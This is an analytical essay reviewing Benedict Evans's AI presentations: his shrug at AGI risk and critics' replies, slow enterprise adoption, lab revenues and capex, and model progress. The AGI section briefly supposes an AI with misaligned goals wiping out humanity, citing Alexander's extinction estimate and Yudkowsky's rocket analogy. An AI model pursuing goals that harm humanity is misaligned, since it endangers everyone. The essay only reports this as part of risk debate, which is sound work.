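Evans ends the part on AGI by contrasting it with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers knew the distance to the moon and the thrust of their rocket, he writes on slide 72, but nobody knows what AGI is, how far away it is, how to get there, how close LLMs are to it or how much better LLMs can get. He concludes that "We don't have a chart for AGI" and asks the audience how they personally prefer to think about risk.

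On the slide, Evans goes straight from what we don't know to the answer he prefers, and he explains his reasoning in the 2024 essay. Given the Saturn rocket's weight, thrust and fuel, Isaac Newton could have worked out whether it would reach the Moon. Nobody can make a similar calculation for LLMs, because there is no theory of general intelligence or of why LLMs work as well as they do. Experts who think AGI is close and experts who don't are therefore both relying on instinct. A survey would give an accurate average of their instincts, but Evans thinks it would create no more certainty than surveying theologians about the nature of God. That leaves the question "do you worry, or shrug?", and Evans shrugs. By default, he expects LLMs to become more software and more automation, as earlier waves of AI did, and he says he prefers this answer. He expects them to cause pain and scandals, "but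 life will go on".

People who worry about AI risk can accept almost all of this and still reject the shrug. The blogger Scott Alexander made the main objection in March 2023 in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten post replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who blogs at Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that no one can foresee the effects of such a radical technology, and that existential risk from AI is only one distant possibility among many. Alexander's "fallacy" is the step from "we can't predict anything about it" to "it'll be fine". He argues that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by having no idea what was going to happen.

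Alexander also considers a possible defense of the argument, which is that none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, so the risk from the next one is close to zero. But one could also say that a species has given rise to a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and the successor then wiped it out, so the risk is close to 100%. The second argument is a rough account of human evolution, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison. Alexander himself put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%.

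Evans is more careful than Cowen is in this exchange. He never says that ignorance makes AI safe, and he admits that the Apollo analogy is flawed because a failed moon mission could not have ended humanity. But "by default" also depends on a comparison. Evans groups AGI with earlier waves of AI and with 200 years of automation that was mostly good for people, and that grouping is what people worried about AGI dispute.

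Evans's talk of preference also leaves out the stakes. Even without knowing how far away AGI is, it can make sense to guard against an unlikely danger if the harm would be severe enough and the precautions are modest enough. The choice also isn't purely personal, since a company that dismisses the risk and keeps building is taking it for everyone else as well.

It is harder to say how likely the danger has to be to justify precautions. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a 1% chance of technology within a decade that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. One commenter replied that the true chance is far below 1%, because LLMs lack abilities an AGI would need, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Without some minimum probability, a large enough stake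 justifies anything, and the precautionary argument becomes Pascal's wager, which Evans himself mentions.

He also doubts that precautions would work, because the technology is public, open models are spreading, and on a scale of decades "you can't ban mathematics". This seems a better argument against precautions than uncertainty does, but it is weaker over a few years. Evans notes that LLMs needed a lot of expensive chips for the time being, and that Nvidia had sold $47.5 billion worth in twelve months. While that lasts, governments could limit access to these chips to require tests or delay development, even if they could never ban the technology for good.

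Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses a moon rocket to argue the other side in his dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem". One character worries that a rocket pointed straight at the moon's place in the sky may still miss it. The rocket stands for AI, and its aim stands for the AI's goals. Evans wants to know how far the rocket has to go, but a chart of that distance wouldn't help with Yudkowsky's worry about where it will go.

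Evans was blunter in conversation, telling Contagious that the AGI debate reminded him of crypto, with "a lot of very cultish people talking to each other" as if it were all self-evident. He was criticizing how they talk, and they could still be right. By May 2024 he was describing serious scientists who had come to think AGI might be much closer than they once believed. He suspected that some warnings came from companies trying to keep out competitors but accepted that plenty were sincere.

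In the same interview he likened a law on "AI" to a law on spreadsheets, which he said would be like blaming Microsoft for the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX because FTX had a spreadsheet. He also compared AI to cars, which raise questions about tax, city planning, emissions and safety that no government can just hand to General Motors. The company can install seat belts but can't make people wear them. Slide 76 likewise shows AI as one of many regulatory problems, including privacy, competition and encryption.

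The spreadsheet comparison works for harms that depend on how people use AI, such as a biased hiring decision or a faked photograph, but works badly for AGI, where the feared danger comes from the system itself. The car is a better comparison, but it supports more regulation than Evans seems to want, because governments set safety standards for cars as well as rules for drivers.

### Ideas from 2000

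The presentation closes with technologies that were no longer exciting. Slide 74 sorts ideas by date. "Maybe people will buy things online" is from 2000, and business software for automation and collaboration is from 2010. Crypto, the metaverse and generative AI are ideas for 2030. (Evans notes that Meta had put $16 billion into virtual reality in the previous twelve months.) The technology industry talks about the newest group, but most software companies are selling the middle one. Evans told Contagious that someone had probably just visited its offices to sell a department an idea from 2005 for $1,000 a month, and that the department would be delighted with it.

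The oldest group was still changing the rest of the economy. Online sales made up 15 to 20% of American retail and were growing, back on their earlier trend after their pandemic jump. More than half of new heterosexual couples in the United States had met online. The world had fewer than 100 million PCs in 1993, and 5 billion people were online by 2023.

Shein is Evans's main example of how long such an idea can take to work. The company connects Chinese clothing manufacturers directly to Western shoppers, and he thought it might sell $40 billion of clothes in 2023. His chart compares it with H&M and Zara but slightly overstates its relative size, because it shows the value of all goods sold through Shein's site and only revenue for the other two. Evans told Contagious that someone could have pitched Shein in 2000, "except it wouldn't have worked". It needed shoppers who were used to buying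 clothes online, and it needed advertising on Facebook and Instagram, which is how the newer Chinese shopping companies find customers.

Evans writes on slide 83 that an apparel analyst should answer whether Shein can last. A TV analyst should say whether streaming will leave television permanently less profitable, and a car analyst whether electric vehicles will do for China what the 1980s did for Japanese carmakers. Software raised these questions, but knowing about software doesn't help much in answering them. Evans applied the same rule to generative AI when Contagious asked how it would affect advertising agencies, saying he didn't know and suggesting they ask people who had run an agency.

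Evans makes the point with cars on slide 84. For the first 50 years people asked what a car was and what a car company was, and for the next 50 they asked what would change once everyone had a car. The slide's picture comes from Walmart, whose big stores with big car parks are part of what changed.

All this supports Evans's expectation that generative AI will take years to change how companies work. Online shopping was an obvious idea by 2000, but more than two decades later physical shops still made most of the sales. Companies have been slow to adopt cloud software too, and in his July essay Evans puts it at barely a quarter of large companies' workflows. A company that is still adopting the ideas of 2010 is unlikely to rebuild itself around an LLM in a year, and most of the people who know how to rebuild it work outside the technology industry.

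Retail may be an unusually slow case, however, because selling clothes online takes warehouses and delivery vans, while a lawyer can try an LLM with just a browser. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. The paper and Evans are partly discussing different things, since Evans has in mind tools that a company must choose, buy, learn and check. An AI that could do most of that work itself would remove much of the delay, though clients and regulators might still be cautious. Evans's forecast of slow change therefore depends on AGI not arriving soon, and he says nobody can know whether it will.

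## How the presentation was received and how its questions stand in late 2026

Few people seem to have written about "AI, and everything else" when it came out, and those who did were brief and mostly friendly. Backer (2023), in *Highlights from Slush 2023*, reported on the keynote for Griffin, a British bank that had sent staff to the conference. Backer found the talk fascinating and summarized it well, from typed commands and menus to the ways incumbents and startups might use AI. But Backer headed the passage "AI will lead to a huge platform shift", which Evans had put as a question, and wrote of "a paradigm shift in computing" in one of the takeaways. On slide 60, Evans had used those two terms for opposite outcomes, one with many single-purpose products and one with far fewer.

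Werdmuller found it reassuring that Evans had "a lot of the same business questions as everybody else", but was disappointed that he didn't mention the ethical ones. The complaint is basically fair, if a little harsh. Evans had a whole part on AGI and a slide that put AI among other regulatory problems such as privacy, but he named those problems and moved on.

The omission was partly deliberate. When Contagious asked Evans a few weeks later about faked images in the 2024 elections, he replied that there was already plenty of fake content and that the issue was distribution. He pointed out that many misleading pictures of the war in Gaza were real photographs of something else. He expected the "moral panic entrepreneurs" who had blamed Facebook for destroying democracy to blame AI next and then find another subject. He did take copyright seriously, and named it first among the things to watch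 in 2024.

Contagious introduced Evans as one of the most "level-headed tech commentators around". Interviewers usually praise their guests, but others have since used similar words. Business of Software, a conference for people who run software companies, recommended his autumn 2025 presentation as "informed and non-hyperbolic". Budd (2026), in *What Designers Should Take From Benedict Evans' Latest AI Deck*, described the next one as more "a set of lenses" than a neat argument.

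### From questions to a provisional thesis

Evans called his next presentation, dated November 2024, "AI eats the world", and used the same title for the three after it. From 2025 he published two a year. A commenter traced the changes between them in the Hacker News thread *AI eats the world (Spring 26)*, started by topherjaynes (2026). The commenter wrote that in November 2024 Evans still treated scaling, usefulness, deployment and business models as unsettled, and that by May 2025 he saw signs that models were becoming commodities and had turned to products, errors and how companies would adopt them.

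The autumn 2025 presentation devoted much more space to money. Evans quoted Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, each promising to increase capex faster or by more in 2026, and charted what was delaying American data centres, including electricity supply. In his newsletter of 9 November 2025, he joked that when he saw OpenAI's $38 billion infrastructure deal with Amazon, he thought the headline might be missing a zero.

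In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach called Evans's framing that autumn "fascinating but incomplete". Dubach accepted the history of platform shifts and the comparison with early spreadsheets, which accountants needed at once but lawyers only admired. But Dubach thought the evidence supported a firmer conclusion than Evans's "we don't know". Dozens of models performed about equally well, OpenAI had cut its API prices by 97% since GPT-3, and consulting firms were booking billions for installing AI. Dubach concluded that profits would go to applications and to companies with their own data, customers and distribution.

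The price cut doesn't by itself show that competition has removed the profit, because the product may have become cheaper to make. Evans later estimated that the efficiency of running models was improving 50 to 100 times a year, and a company whose costs fall that fast can cut prices and still make a profit. The similarity of the models is better evidence, at least for uses where people don't notice the remaining differences.

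By May 2026 Evans had moved most of the way to Dubach's position. He set out "a provisional thesis" in four steps. Chat is a poor way to use a model, so most uses need an app. The AI labs can't build, or have their models generate, all the apps. Models are commodities without network effects, meaning that a model doesn't become more useful to one customer because others use it. Models will therefore become infrastructure, and innovation will move to the products built on them. He added that these answers might be wrong.

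Evans compared AI labs with mobile networks in 2010, which also had explosive demand, limited capacity and prices that bore little relation to what customers were doing. Mobile networks grew into a trillion-dollar industry, but other companies built the services that made smartphones valuable. The analogy is imperfect because writing software is one of the things AI models do best, whereas a phone network couldn't have written Uber's software, so the thesis depends heavily on the second step.

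The third step has held up reasonably well. In his February 2026 essay "How will OpenAI compete?", summarized in Benedict's Newsletter (2026), Evans argued that OpenAI had no unique technology and a large but not very committed audience. In his newsletter of 12 July 2026, he reported that Anthropic had led with its Fable model for a couple of weeks before OpenAI drew roughly level. The leading labs had been overtaking one another every month or two since the start of 2025, and he saw no clear way for any of them to stay ahead.

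In his September essay *AI, tools and transformation* (Evans, 2026), Evans defended the second step. He argued against the idea that apps will die out because everyone will ask a model for the software they need or have it do the task itself. Evans thinks this idea appeals to Silicon Valley because people there build tools for a living. A good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about cases and clients, and may never notice that a tedious task could be automated. Even someone who notices may not know what the tool should do. Many successful software companies came after half a dozen others that had worked on the same problem and got it wrong.

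Other people also have to use the tool. Changing how a company pays its suppliers may involve 500 people, five departments and several sets of regulations, so no employee can do it alone by writing a good prompt. Evans describes a range from "improvised" work, done in spreadsheets, email and shared folders, to "institutionalised" work, done in software that everyone must use in the same way. A small firm that hires five graduates a year can track them in a spreadsheet. The accounting firm PwC hires 3,000 or 4,000 and needs a dedicated system, although a team inside PwC may go back to a spreadsheet because the system is too rigid. When an improvised task becomes frequent and risky enough, the company buys a product to get security, maintenance and somebody to hold responsible.

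This is Evans's best answer to the possibility that people will generate small tools on request and never need a company to make them. His point about noticing the task is the weaker half, because it assumes that AI acts only on request. He says that an engineer walking around a law firm can see opportunities that the lawyers miss. An AI agent with access to the firm's files and email might find them too. But it still couldn't make five departments agree, and somebody would still have to answer for its mistakes.

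Evans's May 2026 slides reuse much of the 2023 presentation, including the infinite interns, the consultant who moves clients in and out of Excel, and the "two answers" rule. He extends the intern image by saying that a million interns could listen to every customer call and report which callers sound strange, but one intern a million times faster could listen to all the calls and notice what they have in common.

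He has also become less reassuring about jobs. In 2023 his examples were clerks and accountants, whose numbers grew as machines made them more productive. The 2026 slides add lift attendants, who were replaced by a button after the manufacturer Otis introduced an automatic lift in 1950. Evans now distinguishes a job from a task, and asks which one the Philippine outsourcing industry does. The industry employs about 2 million people and makes up 8% of the country's GDP.

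Evans's December 2023 presentation had 11 slides on AGI, and his May 2026 presentation has none. His expectation for AI has hardly changed. He told Contagious in early 2024 that in ten years AI would be "just software", unless it became AGI "and kills us all". On Farnam Street's podcast he again said that in ten years "it'll just be software", and the podcast summarises his view as being that AI is the biggest change since the iPhone, but not the new electricity. Leaving out AGI makes the presentation more practical for companies, but it also omits the one possibility for which earlier platforms are no guide, by Evans's own account.

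Evans returned to Slush in November 2026 with a new presentation called "AI Questions".

### What people use it for

Evans's first question in 2023 was what generative AI was useful for. ChatGPT then had 100 million weekly users. By his May 2026 slides it had more than 900 million, and about 5% of them, roughly 45 million people, paid. Evans describes consumer use as "a mile wide and an inch deep", because at least 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in the whole of 2025. That threshold is rather demanding, since someone who asked two questions a day would send only 730. He puts the point better in an earlier passage that Willison quotes, where he says that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, "it hasn't changed their life". OpenAI calls the difference between what models can do and what people do with them a "capability gap". Evans suspects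 that the term is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet fit what most people need.

Use at work looks similar. Evans charts Gallup's figures for American workplaces up to December 2025 and sees rapid growth, but asks how people get from "I used it last week" to needing the tool every day. Many companies hadn't got beyond trials in 2025. Dubach noted that year that a quarter of chief information officers had launched something, while 40% didn't expect to have AI in regular use until 2026 or later.

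The effect on companies' results is harder to see. Evans's slides use a December 2025 survey of American finance chiefs, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. He concludes from it that companies automate the obvious tasks first and that innovation takes longer, and he notes that easily deployed uses are hard to measure. Programming is the big exception. Evans illustrates it with a chart of companies' AI spending by type of work, captioned "ChatGPT, make me a chart of product-market fit". The chart comes from his former employer Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, but few people dispute that coding tools have succeeded.

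The evidence on usefulness favors the view that AI is "like every other platform shift". Some workers needed it almost at once, many others try it now and then, and companies are taking years to reorganize around it. The number of people who have tried it grew much faster than in earlier shifts, but Evans had expected that of a free website.

### Who has made money

In 2023 the companies selling chips and computing were clearly gaining from AI, while the labs that made the models earned little by comparison. By May 2026 Evans was describing "unprecedented growth" in the monthly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. His chart counts OpenAI's revenue net and Anthropic's gross, so the two lines aren't strictly comparable. When Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing in October, Butcher (2026) reported in *Monday's Tech & Venture Briefing* that its revenue was growing explosively,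 but alongside "even larger losses".

The larger risk is how much the company has promised to spend. Butcher put its data-centre commitments at around $800 billion, which makes sense only if Anthropic keeps growing quickly. Lorica (2026) identifies two further risks in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*: Anthropic's dependence on coding and competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

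Evans's thesis is compatible with the labs' growth. He argues that labs can for now charge according to what the work is worth to the customer because demand far exceeds supply, and he doubts this will last. He may be right, but this explanation makes the thesis hard to test while the shortage continues. Coding also counts somewhat against him. It is the most successful application so far, and Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their own coding agents instead of leaving that business to companies that build on their models.

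Capex has grown enormously, although the usual comparison exaggerates the increase. Evans's figure of $100 billion for 2023 covers three cloud companies, while his $400 billion for 2025 also includes Meta. TechNews' *模型已商品化，算力不再是萬靈丹* (2026), a Taiwanese article about Evans's views, gives the same total for the four companies and describes a fourfold increase in two years, probably by comparing them with the earlier three. The four planned to spend $700 billion in 2026. Evans compares this with about $300 billion a year for the world's telecoms companies and $1 trillion for oil and gas. Companies that used to pay for such investment from the cash they earned were now looking for other ways to finance it.

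Investors have begun to doubt that the spending will pay off. Butcher (2026) reported in *Pathfounders Newsletter* at the end of October that big technology companies had lost nearly $900 billion in market value as Wall Street questioned the cost. Alphabet accounted for about $500 billion of that, in its worst day ever. Neither this fall in share prices nor the earlier rise shows whether building the data centres was wise.

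The financial evidence favors neither answer yet. Heavy early investment, nervous markets and uncertainty about who will profit are all common in platform shifts. But the companies that make the models have grown faster than a supplier of commodity infrastructure normally would, and nobody has seen their prices in a market with enough computing power to meet demand.

### How good the models have become

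One of Evans's three possibilities in 2023 was that progress would flatten out, but by late 2026 there was little sign of that. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. It calls the task length at which a model succeeds half the time the model's time horizon. In March 2025 METR reported that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and that this figure had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks are mostly in software, where results are easier to check than in most office work, and an employer would want a person working alone to succeed far more than half the time.

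A more recent and more striking example comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

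The proof also changes the problem of the infinite interns. In 2023 Evans assumed that a person would check the interns' work, which limited how much of it anyone could use. No person could check 17.4 million lines, but a computer can, and it rejects any wrong step. Evans had allowed for this by May 2026, when he wrote that AI can automate anything "where verification is scalable". The proof also fits the possibility he raised with the two steering wheels, that a model may become good enough for its lack of understanding not to matter, because a checked proof is correct whether or not the model that found it understands prime numbers.

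This evidence favors something larger than a platform shift. PCs and smartphones also improved quickly, but they gave people better tools for intellectual work and did little of it themselves. Evans's observation that no lab keeps its lead is consistent with this, because all the labs can advance together. But most work has no equivalent of Lean. A legal strategy or an advertising campaign can't be checked line by line, so progress in mathematics and code may be weaker evidence about those kinds of work.

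Evans had also asked what tests of AI measure. His May 2026 slides mention the "jagged frontier", a common phrase for the way models succeed at some very hard tasks and fail at others that look easier. People can't safely assume that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also count the steering wheels in a picture, as they would with a mathematician.

This unevenness supports Evans's suspicion that a high score means something different for a model than for a person. It favors neither of his larger answers, because an unreliable model could still transform work that a computer can check, and a reliable one could end up as ordinary software. But it complicates his May 2026 thesis, because his chart showing that models have become commodities relies on a combined benchmark score, and two models with the same score may fail at different things.
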